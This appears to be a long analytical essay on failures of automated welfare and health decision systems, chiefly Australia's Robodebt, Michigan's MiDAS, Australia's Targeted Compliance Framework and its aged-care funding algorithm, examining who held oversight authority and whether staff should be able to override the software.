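A hypothetical casual worker earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. He claims no benefit in those fortnights. In the other 13, he has no work, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit. His employer lists him as employed all year, so averaging his annual income assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. He now appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. Averaging also understates his income in the fortnights when he worked, but he claimed no benefit then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

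Officials had seldom used averaging before, and then usually when the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. The operating department knew how unreliable averaging was without that agreement. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount an officer had worked out by hand.

The scheme depended on removing officers from the reviews, because they would have needed about 43 years at the old rate to get through its 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Recipients instead had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time to keep it. Those who failed could face a debt with a 10% penalty. The department then took money from their current benefits, sent debt collectors or seized their tax refunds. A whistleblower later said officers were not allowed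 to check the automated result against evidence the person had already supplied.

### Who could have stopped it before it started

In late 2014, the policy department's lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 one of its managers strongly advised against the proposal. The department sent its objections to Mark Withnell, the operating department's general manager for business integrity. He passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". His department's next draft of the ministerial brief no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation.

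The brief that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed on 20 February 2015 mentioned legislative change, but the reason for it was not obvious from the text. The version that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March did not explicitly mention averaging. It stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

The policy department could have objected again, since the proposal went to Cabinet as part of its own minister's budget submission. It didn't, partly because Withnell had assured two of its officials that the scheme would not use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that he had intentionally misled the officials and that this was serious corrupt conduct. The policy department had formal authority over the law, but the operating department knew what the system would do. Serena Wilson,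 the deputy secretary responsible at the policy department, accepted the assurance and did not later check whether the operating department had kept to it. The Royal Commission concluded that she avoided asking too closely because the operating department resisted advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed.

The two inquiries disagree about the minister. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because the brief he signed and the later submission contradicted each other and he failed to ask why. Morrison rejected the findings against him (The New Daily, 2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him of corrupt conduct, reasoning that the submission was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget and that ministers working at that pace have to rely on their departments' sign-off. If that is right, the minister's approval was a formality on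 the point that mattered, and the other members of the Cabinet committee were in an even worse position to check it.

Nobody in the compliance branch properly involved the operating department's lawyers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to the branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and pressure from a superior to deliver. It considered it very likely that, with competent independent legal advice at this stage, the scheme would have been approved only with new legislation, if at all.

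A pilot in May and June 2015 gave the department another chance to catch the problem. It contacted 2,600 recipients, and about 60% did not respond. At that rate, most reviews in the full scheme would end in averaged debts that were probably wrong. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but an email from November 2015, about four months after the scheme began, recorded that Withnell had decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether Campbell had learned of the results another way.

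### Staff warnings and a partial halt

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that the new process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her directors. None of them could change the rule. Meanwhile, managers told the minister about record numbers of reviews and large savings, and left the staff's concerns out of his briefings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when a unit's superiors can count its output but not its mistakes.

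The fully online version launched in July 2016, and complaints about it were national news by December. On 6 January 2017 the department's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging and learned that the department had never obtained any. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on his request because she feared what the advice would reveal to the Ombudsman. It referred her to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

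The department partly used its authority to stop the system that year. It added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt, and from February to August 2017 it suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but not completed a review, then resumed it. Australia's Public Service Commissioner later found that Campbell had caused the restart when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate, according to The New Daily (2024). The people who could halt the process had also promised the savings, and they could end the halt without showing anyone that the method had improved.

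### What the Ombudsman learned in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints against federal departments and is independent of them. In January 2017, its acting head, Richard Glenn, opened an investigation that covered whether the scheme followed the law.

His staff met officials from both departments on 16 January. The policy officials there knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Within days, one of them asked for a second opinion from a lawyer who had helped write that advice. The lawyer advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission considered the new advice wrong and found that the official's pressure had influenced it.

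On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked the policy department for its legal basis. Staff drafted a reply that attached both pieces of advice, but the 2014 advice was not sent. Meanwhile the operating department had given investigators the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, and they asked about its reference to legislative change. On 1 March the policy department sent both pieces of advice and said, incorrectly, that the operating department had since adjusted the process to deal with the earlier concerns.

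The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. It cleared a colleague whom the Royal Commission had also blamed. The Anti-Corruption Commission made these findings on the civil standard of proof, and decided it did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either Wilson or Withnell for prosecution.

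Glenn had both pieces of advice before he published, so deception does not fully explain the outcome. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that he told the Royal Commission he had still doubted the scheme's lawfulness and should have referred the question to a tribunal. His office could have compelled answers about gaps in the material it received, but it relied on cooperation. Officials in the operating department treated the report's wording as negotiable. The final version left out questions about legality that a draft had raised. An appendix contained a letter from the head of the policy department, who vouched for the scheme's lawfulness without having made his own enquiries.

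Both departments then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good". An overseer that publishes a report without answering the main question can make a system harder to challenge. Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office deserved strong criticism, but asks whether staying silent on legality was a mistake it was entitled to make. Some caution about legality was defensible because an ombudsman can't give a binding ruling on what a statute means, but publishing the department's assurance without the doubts is harder to defend.

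### How it ended and what it cost

The scheme ended only after two recipients with lawyers sued. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt within days. Deanna Amato sued in June. In both cases the government tried to avoid a ruling on the averaging method. But the litigation forced its lawyers to assess its chances, and in March they advised that Masterton had good prospects. The department took five months to refer the question to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who answered on 24 September that the method was unlawful. The responsible minister learned of this on 29 October and ordered a stop on 8 November. The policy department, which was responsible for the legislation, had received the opinion only the day before.

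The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. It had projected savings of $4.772 billion in its budget papers. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the inquiry estimated that the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

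### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Michigan, the agency had removed the human check openly, so there was less concealment to uncover. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared records on people who had claimed unemployment benefits to find discrepancies, and issued findings of fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases going back as far as 2007. Bridge Michigan has reported that the lack of human involvement was part of the design.

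The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a 2016 review that a member of Congress requested and the US Department of Labor took part in. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965 of those they re-examined.

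The rate doesn't apply to all 53,633 cases. The first review covered cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 that the computer had identified but staff had also worked on, and published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported a wider count that followed in August.

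| Fraud findings re-examined | Number reviewed | Number reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Identified by the computer, with some staff involvement (results to May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| All people given a fraud penalty who had not appealed (August 2017) | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | 70% |

All three rates concern findings of fraud, so someone whose finding the agency reversed may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, though it had little reason to exaggerate its errors. The state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone would be weak evidence, because people with strong cases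 are more likely to appeal, but the first review found almost the same rate among cases that the agency selected.

The middle row is most useful for deciding who should hold the controls. Findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automatic ones, which suggests that involving a person helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Nearly half of the findings with staff involvement were still wrong, and in 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Staff who worked from an averaged wage could repeat the computer's mistake, just as two reviewers of Joan Pettit's claim would both trust the outdated wage in the register.

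The agency's managers could have stopped MiDAS at any time but took 22 months to do so. The process had no step where caseworkers could object. The accused could appeal, but the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify them properly, so many of them missed the deadline. The auditor's findings, the federal involvement and the congressman's request all came after the automatic findings had ended. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017.

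The settlements came even later. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced an agreement in a federal lawsuit. It bound the agency to the practices it had adopted since 2015, including a rule that only trained staff may determine fraud. By August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million. The $20 million settlement that Dedyaev counts as the end of the affair was in addition to those refunds. Michigan has since awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the software.

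### When the gatekeeper gains from refusals

Moving a check outside the agency doesn't help if the outsider profits from the same errors. Robodebt's private debt collectors earned commission on the money they recovered, whether or not the person owed it.

The United States is now testing a similar form of payment for decisions about medical care. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally required few patients to get approval before treatment. A model called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) started in six states in January 2026. Under it, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, and receive a share of what Medicare saves when they turn down care that it shouldn't cover. Federal officials say that a licensed clinician must make every refusal, and that the companies' pay also depends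 on the quality of their work. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) note in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that private insurers have used automated approvals to deny care for years, and that doctors, patients and lawmakers opposed bringing the practice into Medicare.

Whether such safeguards outweigh the incentive depends on how often someone discovers a wrong refusal. Suppose a company keeps 10% of savings and wrongly refuses a $4,000 treatment. It earns $400 if the refusal stands. If patients overturn one wrong refusal in ten, the company expects to gain $360 from each, and a penalty of $3,600 per reversal would cancel that gain. If patients overturn only one in 2,000, the penalty would have to be about $800,000. Such a low rate is plausible, since the collection by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, reports that outside tribunals corrected 0.05% of robodebts, or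 one in 2,000.

Medicare could avoid relying on appeals by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals and charging the company for each error they find. The total saved is a poor measure of the model's success, because refusing needed treatment adds to it just as refusing wasteful treatment does. A clinician's signature on a refusal is a safeguard only if the clinician has time to read the file and doesn't need the company's approval to keep the job.

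A vendor can also try to please its client without being offered a bonus. Osman, Paul and Weil obtained minutes of meetings between Nebraska's Medicaid agency and consultants building an algorithm to decide who qualifies for care at home under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The consultants offered to adjust the algorithm so that a smaller percentage of current recipients would qualify, if the state wished. One consultant said it was "a myth" that eligibility is clear-cut.

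The minutes record an offer but don't establish that Nebraska accepted it, and Osman and colleagues campaign against this kind of automation. The consultant had a point, since somebody has to decide how much need is enough. But that is a policy decision, and the agency that pays for the care could have made it in a private meeting by changing a setting, without the public comment required to change written regulations. The agency could then have told the public that an objective tool had identified the right people.

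### Why outside overseers did not stop Robodebt

The Michigan case fits fairly well with the idea that a separate body should hold the controls, but Robodebt doesn't, because at least five outside bodies had some power over that scheme, in addition to the policy department and the Ombudsman.

| Body | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Set aside one person's debt | Ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt; the department did not appeal and carried on with other cases |
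| Office of Legal Services Coordination | Ask departments to report significant legal problems | Asked in January 2017 and accepted that there was nothing to report; it could not compel an answer |
| Information Commissioner | Investigate misuse of personal data, with power to demand documents | Chose narrow assessments, which carried no such power |
| Tax office | Withhold data that it could not lawfully share | Asked how the department was using the data, learned little and kept supplying it |
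| Federal Court | Rule on whether the method was lawful | Two lawsuits in 2019 led to the legal advice that ended the scheme |

Control of information explains much of this. The tribunal had the right answer two and a half years before the scheme ended, but it didn't publish first-level decisions. Other claimants and even other tribunal members might never hear of those decisions, and only the department saw the pattern across them.

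Renée Leon, who took over the operating department in September 2017, had not designed the scheme and had no past decisions to defend. She still ended up defending it, because what she knew about it came from people who did have a stake in it. When a critical tribunal ruling reached her in early 2018, she asked whether the department had made an error, and her chief lawyer assured her that it had not. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer had overstated the case, though the National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared the lawyer of corruption. A year after that assurance, Leon told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed a section on legality from a second report.

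The policy itself was also unlawful, which limits what technical oversight could have done. The software calculated averages as its designers intended. A reviewer who tested each release against its specification would have approved it, and an operational unit that ran it perfectly would still have issued wrongful debts. To catch the problem, someone had to compare the specification with the statute. The policy department's lawyers did so in 2014, before anyone had built the system, but no rule required their answer to reach Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission suggests that no budget measure of this kind should go to ministers without a written opinion from an independent lawyer.

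The effect of political pressure is harder to judge. The Royal Commission described a public service in which officials knew how much the government wanted savings and feared bringing bad news. That pressure also reached the policy department, whose minister was promoting the scheme, and a second department under the same minister would probably have felt it too. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the policy department draft advice so unwelcome that officials paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. However, the National Anti-Corruption Commission heard no evidence from officials that Morrison had told them to avoid new legislation. Some of the pressure may have come from what officials assumed he wanted, and a minister can correct such assumptions only by asking for objections.

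These explanations overlap, and one case can't separate them. In the lawsuits, unlike in the earlier checks, the department couldn't choose what question the court would answer, settle the wording of the judgment or confine a ruling on the method to one person's debt, and this difference bears on all three explanations. An overseer needs similar independence from the people it checks, and an office that can only request documents and recommend changes doesn't have it. Australia has since required officials to assist the Ombudsman, and the Royal Commission also urged the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. A duty to assist would have made the replies of February and March 2017 riskier to send, but it would not have made Glenn publish his doubts.

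Missouri's experience was more encouraging. In 2018 its Medicaid agency published a draft of its new home care algorithm before using it. Legal advocates, care providers and technical experts tested the draft and projected that more than half of the people then receiving care would lose it. The agency changed the algorithm, and the final version removed far fewer people, according to Osman and colleagues, whose organisation took part in the audit. The outside reviewers could not have blocked the release, but they had the rules early enough to calculate the effects, and the agency could not control what they found. Some long-time recipients still lost their care because the state had kept the power to set the eligibility threshold.

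## What happens when control is split and no one owns the whole?

For more than two years, the software in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework cancelled people's payments in a way the law no longer allowed. Two agencies shared control, and each team relied on what it thought another team knew. Robodebt depended partly on officials hiding what the software would do, but nobody had to hide anything for this failure to happen. The main account is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), from an investigation the office opened on its own initiative.

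### A penalty with one human step

The framework, which began in July 2018, penalises unemployed people on income support who miss compulsory tasks, such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) owns both the policy and the computer system. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and decides on the penalties. Outsourced employment services firms, known as providers, set the tasks for most people and report missed ones.

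Someone who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can manage their tasks, they enter the "Penalty Zone". The next missed task costs them a week's payment, and the one after that costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

For each missed task in this zone, a Services Australia officer investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer isn't satisfied, she records a failure in the system. After a third failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

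### When "must" became "may"

This process originally matched the statute, under which the decision-maker "must" penalise a person who persistently missed tasks and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". An officer who found no excuse now also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was a suitable response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

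Neither agency added this step, so officers kept recording failures and the software kept cancelling payments without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. His second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 of them, affecting 964 people, before DEWR's secretary paused them on 4 July 2024. Some accounts give a figure ten times too high. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, for example, reports 9,642 people, apparently because someone read the footnote number after "964" as another digit.

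The code became unlawful on 8 April 2022, although nobody had changed it. Even a strict requirement to approve every release would not have prompted a review, because there was no new version to approve.

### What each team assumed

DEWR's policy team thought of the amendment as tidying up. The department told the Ombudsman that it was meant to "better reflect existing practice and procedures", so nobody planned to change any process. (DEWR was part of a larger education and employment department until July 2022, but the Ombudsman uses the one name throughout.)

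The policy team did not fully explain the automation when it gave the department's lawyers drafting instructions, because it thought they already understood it. The lawyers, who thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant, did not consider how it would affect automated cancellations. DEWR later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The policy team knew that the software cancelled payments by itself and the lawyers knew that the new section called for a decision, so either could have found the problem by telling the other what it knew.

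The Ombudsman blames both the policy team and the lawyers. The policy team should have briefed the lawyers properly, especially as DEWR's IT staff had already found an error in the system in April 2020. The lawyers should have looked beyond the stated intention and asked how officers would exercise the new discretion, because it was so broad.

In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. DEWR said that changing "must" to "may" would provide flexibility, and that it did not want to change policies or processes at this stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later, on 27 April. Afterwards DEWR wrote that, as it understood the discussion, "no SA [Services Australia] impacts have been identified", but that the agencies could reassess if any came up.

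That email is the only evidence the Ombudsman saw of how the agencies settled the question. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not produce any record of its reasoning. The Ombudsman accepts that the agencies were working fast on a large bill, which the government introduced on 27 May 2021. But haste explains less of what happened after that, because the amendment took effect more than ten months later and neither agency reconsidered the question in the meantime.

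DEWR also said it had consulted other bodies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of this. He doubts these bodies could have helped much, because they would have known about the automation only if DEWR had told them.

### Why both agencies' checks missed the error

Both agencies had quality checks, and some of them covered the very decisions that were going wrong.

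| Check | Run by | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests before a release | DEWR | Whether the code followed the business rules |
| Reviews of demerits and of people entering the Penalty Zone | DEWR | Individual decisions and providers' records |
| Quality Management Application | Services Australia | Whether decisions had support in legislation, policy and internal messages |
| Adverse Customer Event Response team, set up in October 2021 | Services Australia | Incidents in which someone suffered serious harm |
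| Case studies for DEWR | Services Australia | Financial penalties and capability assessments, "as required" |

Business rules are the written instructions programmers work from. The Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's tests ever compared the software with the law itself. Services Australia's quality checks did refer to legislation, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so its checkers would have had no reason to mark such a case as an error. Every reviewer started from the same false belief, so adding more would hardly have helped.

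DEWR was able to find ordinary coding faults, and identified five errors in the system between 2020 and 2024. The first two kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, more people than the unlawful cancellations affected. DEWR identified the first error in April 2020 but didn't release the fixes for both until August and September 2023. Those fixes caused the third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

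DEWR acknowledged in its response to the Ombudsman that governance and assurance for the framework were "fragmented across legal, policy and operations". Staff could compare the code with the business rules, and lawyers could interpret the statute, but no check required anyone to compare the code with the statute.

### Ten months from the first warning to the pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024, paused the cancellations in July and received the final advice in September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have paused as soon as it heard of the risk, but he thinks the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. In his view, the department's delay left job seekers with a risk that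 the department could have carried itself.

A pause would have been cheap, so cost was not a reason for the department to wait for certainty. The 985 cancellations took place over almost 27 months, about 37 a month. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received $872,963.80 in compensation, an average of about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of income support. At that rate, each month of pausing would have meant paying out about $53,000 that the department might otherwise have lawfully withheld. Some people might also have taken their tasks less seriously if they knew the final penalty was suspended, but DEWR did not announce the pause in July anyway.

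The public learned of it from a note in DEWR's quarterly data on 28 November 2024, a day after its staff first briefed the Ombudsman. He thought the department should have told him in July, so that his office could deal properly with complaints from the people affected.

Pausing one kind of cancellation also left others running. After the July decision, the system wrongly cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section of the law, which applies to people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The secretary paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports 45 cancellations between October and December of that year. If these are the same 45 people, the software kept cancelling payments after the second pause, and someone needed to check that the decision to stop had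 taken effect.

### The Deloitte review

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to check the system against operational policy and business rules. According to Austaxpolicy, this included checking whether people could trace the coded rules back to the law and policies behind them. The Ombudsman's summary says the review found that the system's logic did not match the policy and the intent of the legislation, and that the system had become increasingly unstable. Repeated changes had produced effects that nobody anticipated. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions.

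The review itself had quality problems. DEWR replaced the July 2025 text in September to correct references and footnotes. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR's secretary because its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes for the final report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) now has a further corrected version, dated 3 February 2026. The Ombudsman's own investigation had reached many of the same findings, so the central criticism doesn't rest on Deloitte alone.

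The firm also stated that it had not been hired to interpret the law. Its warning that the system risked producing unlawful results was therefore a reason to get legal advice, and DEWR ran a separate legal review to decide whether the decision-making was lawful. Even the repair began with different groups examining the software and the law, so somebody still had to combine their findings.

### The protections Parliament asked for

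The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards for people who use digital employment services, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. Welfare groups had warned about automation during the parliamentary inquiry into the bill, and the government added the requirement in response to such concerns.

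DEWR drafted a framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, the secretary postponed the framework to keep it consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason for having no framework, because the secretary could have made one and revised it later. The Act set no deadline, but the Ombudsman considered a delay of more than three years unreasonable.

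It is less clear that the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman thinks its safeguards, which included a duty to take reasonable steps to quality-assure the design of automated processes, could have reduced the risk. But DEWR regarded the draft as writing down protections that mostly existed already, and those protections had missed the error. A framework would have helped if it had led someone to test the software against the amended section, but much less if it had only given the existing checks a legal basis.

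DEWR opened a new draft of its *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines* to public comment from 31 August to 28 September 2026. The draft sets out principles and provides for a public register that the department would update every year. DEWR aims to bring it into force in 2027, about five years after Parliament required it.

### The second report and the restart

The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, covers compensation and the providers. The Ombudsman found DEWR's approach to compensation unfair and unreasonable because people had to find old records to claim further losses caused by the department's error. The average payment of about $1,445 replaces the missing income support but leaves little to cover a lost tenancy or a bad debt. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service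 over most of the same period.

The report also found that providers gave Services Australia too little information about people's circumstances, both for assessing whether they could manage their tasks and for investigating missed ones. As a result, an officer who was entirely free to decide against a cancellation might not know that the person was ill or homeless. Reviewers overturned a high share of providers' decisions, but DEWR didn't seem to act against poor providers on a matching scale.

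DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government set aside $44 million for repairs, mostly to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In August 2026 the department's secretary wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) that cancellations for persistently missed tasks would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027.

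DEWR resumed two other penalties on 26 October 2026: suspensions for people who refuse suitable work, and cancellations for people who don't reconnect within four weeks. The cancellation rule is the one that was wrongly applied to the 45 people in 2024. DEWR had also found that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few.

Five welfare organisations on the department's own reference group opposed the restart in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They said DEWR had not answered their questions about whether the framework was lawful, and that it had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. That estimate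 comes from a campaigning group, and the Ombudsman has made no finding on it, though his second report mentions concerns about the four-week rule. If the estimate is even roughly right, the 964 cases are a small part of the problem.

### What a single owner or a joint sign-off would have caught

The most damaging gap was between teams in the same department, so putting one body in charge of the whole system would not necessarily have closed it. DEWR's policy, legal and IT staff all worked under one secretary, who had full formal authority over the system and could halt the cancellations. Under social security law, a decision made by computer counts as the secretary's own. It was harder to tell who had real authority, because exercising it required knowing both what the statute said and what the software did.

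Merging the two agencies would not have supplied that knowledge, and it might have removed the only challenge anyone raised before the bill reached Parliament. That challenge and the 2023 warning both came from outside the department, from people who had not worked on the policy and noticed that the wording mattered. Keeping the agencies separate helped get the question raised in 2021, but nobody had a duty to pursue it until there was a proper answer.

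A single owner would probably have caught the error if her job had included comparing the law with the code. The comparison is fairly simple. The owner lists each decision the section requires and finds the screen or line of code where it is made. For the amended section, she would have found a place for deciding on the excuse but none for deciding whether to cancel. She would also have needed to repeat the comparison whenever the law changed, even if nobody planned to change the software. An owner without that duty could easily have accepted the policy team's assurance that nothing would change. An owner with targets to meet might have preferred not to look, as Robodebt's managers did.

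Whether a joint sign-off by DEWR and Services Australia would have helped depends on what they had to sign. After the April 2021 meeting, both agencies believed that no process needed to change, so signing a statement to that effect would only have recorded their shared mistake. The contradiction would have been obvious if the lawyers had been required to write down what an officer must now decide, and the system's managers to write down what the software did once an officer recorded a failure.

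Neither arrangement would have done much about the coding errors, which required better testing and quicker repairs, or about the limited information from providers. A joint sign-off could also have lengthened the ten-month delay if both agencies had needed to agree before pausing the cancellations.

One case can't show how often divided control fails, because ombudsmen rarely investigate agencies where nothing went wrong, but it can help in judging proposed repairs. Duggan reports that DEWR and Services Australia now have a protocol on their roles when the government drafts legislation, including whom they must consult. But the agencies also consulted each other in 2021. The Ombudsman had asked for a more specific document that names who is responsible for making sure automated systems comply with administrative law.

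## Should front-line staff be able to override the system?

The Targeted Compliance Framework did not include a step for officers to decide whether cancelling a payment was appropriate. Australia's home care system had a similar step, but the government deliberately removed it. Since 1 November 2025, software has decided how much publicly funded help an older person gets at home. The assessor who interviewed the person can't change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong.

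Critics want assessors to be able to override the system. They have a good case against this particular system, but the wider evidence on overrides is mixed, because people who are free to correct a computer often don't.

### From an interview to a funding level

Assessors work for organisations under contract to the government. The Australian National Audit Office's web page *Aged care single assessment system* reports that the health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for this work in December 2024. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It contains 11 clinical instruments, which are standard tests with their own scoring, and the assessor uses the ones the person's condition requires. In a 2023 trial, the instruments included a mobility index, a depression scale and a test of memory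 and thinking designed for Indigenous people in the Kimberley region.

An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, according to papers the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can do, such as washing without help. The second covers how well other people already meet her needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and support.

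The result is one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that she isn't eligible for ongoing help. Level 1 is worth $10,731 a year and level 8 $78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level therefore raises or lowers a person's funding by about $5,300 to $20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.

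None of this requires artificial intelligence. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains that the algorithm applies criteria in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the department says it isn't aware of any AI in these assessments. In an internal email in October 2025, an official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. But the same email says the Rules set out only the first two layers of the algorithm and omit the third, which consists of regression equations that give each factor a weight.

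A person still makes the decision in law. An "assessment delegate" approves the services and decides the level, but the Aged Care Act requires her to follow the criteria in the Rules, so she has almost no real authority over the level.

### How the department closed off the override

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that earlier guidance had promised assessors an override. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That was well over a year before the new system began. The aged care news site HelloCare (2026) reports that the decision was made without public consultation or announcement. The department prepared talking points for calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch, when it would publish a manual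 with the new limits.

The manual lets assessors override the software for short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care and care after a hospital stay, and for moving into residential care. Assessors who recommend ongoing help at home must accept the software's result. They may not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department's prepared answers also rule out an exception for First Nations people, although they encourage assessors to use the culturally appropriate tests.

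One of the department's two reasons for forbidding overrides was legal. It read section 81-10 as prescribing who belongs at each level, with no room to approve a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section doesn't mention overrides, and that nobody had told the Senate committee scrutinising such rules that guidelines would forbid them. The department was probably right about the law, because officials need a legal power to depart from fixed criteria, and the section's silence doesn't give them one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no such authority. But the department had helped create this legal framework, so the wording doesn't settle whether assessors should have that authority.

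The other reason was consistency, which deserves more weight. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, but they may not if one assessor is more generous than another. Money is also limited, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors in one city raised levels freely, people elsewhere might wait longer. However, an algorithm can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it underestimates the needs of everyone with a certain disease.

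The override button remained in the software for the permitted cases, and the system prompts anyone who uses it for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use regularly from 1 November and to raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Each forbidden override marks a case where a trained person thought the software was wrong, so the records could also have helped the department find faults in the algorithm. The papers describe the records mainly as a way to correct the assessors, although the department also planned to review the algorithm's results.

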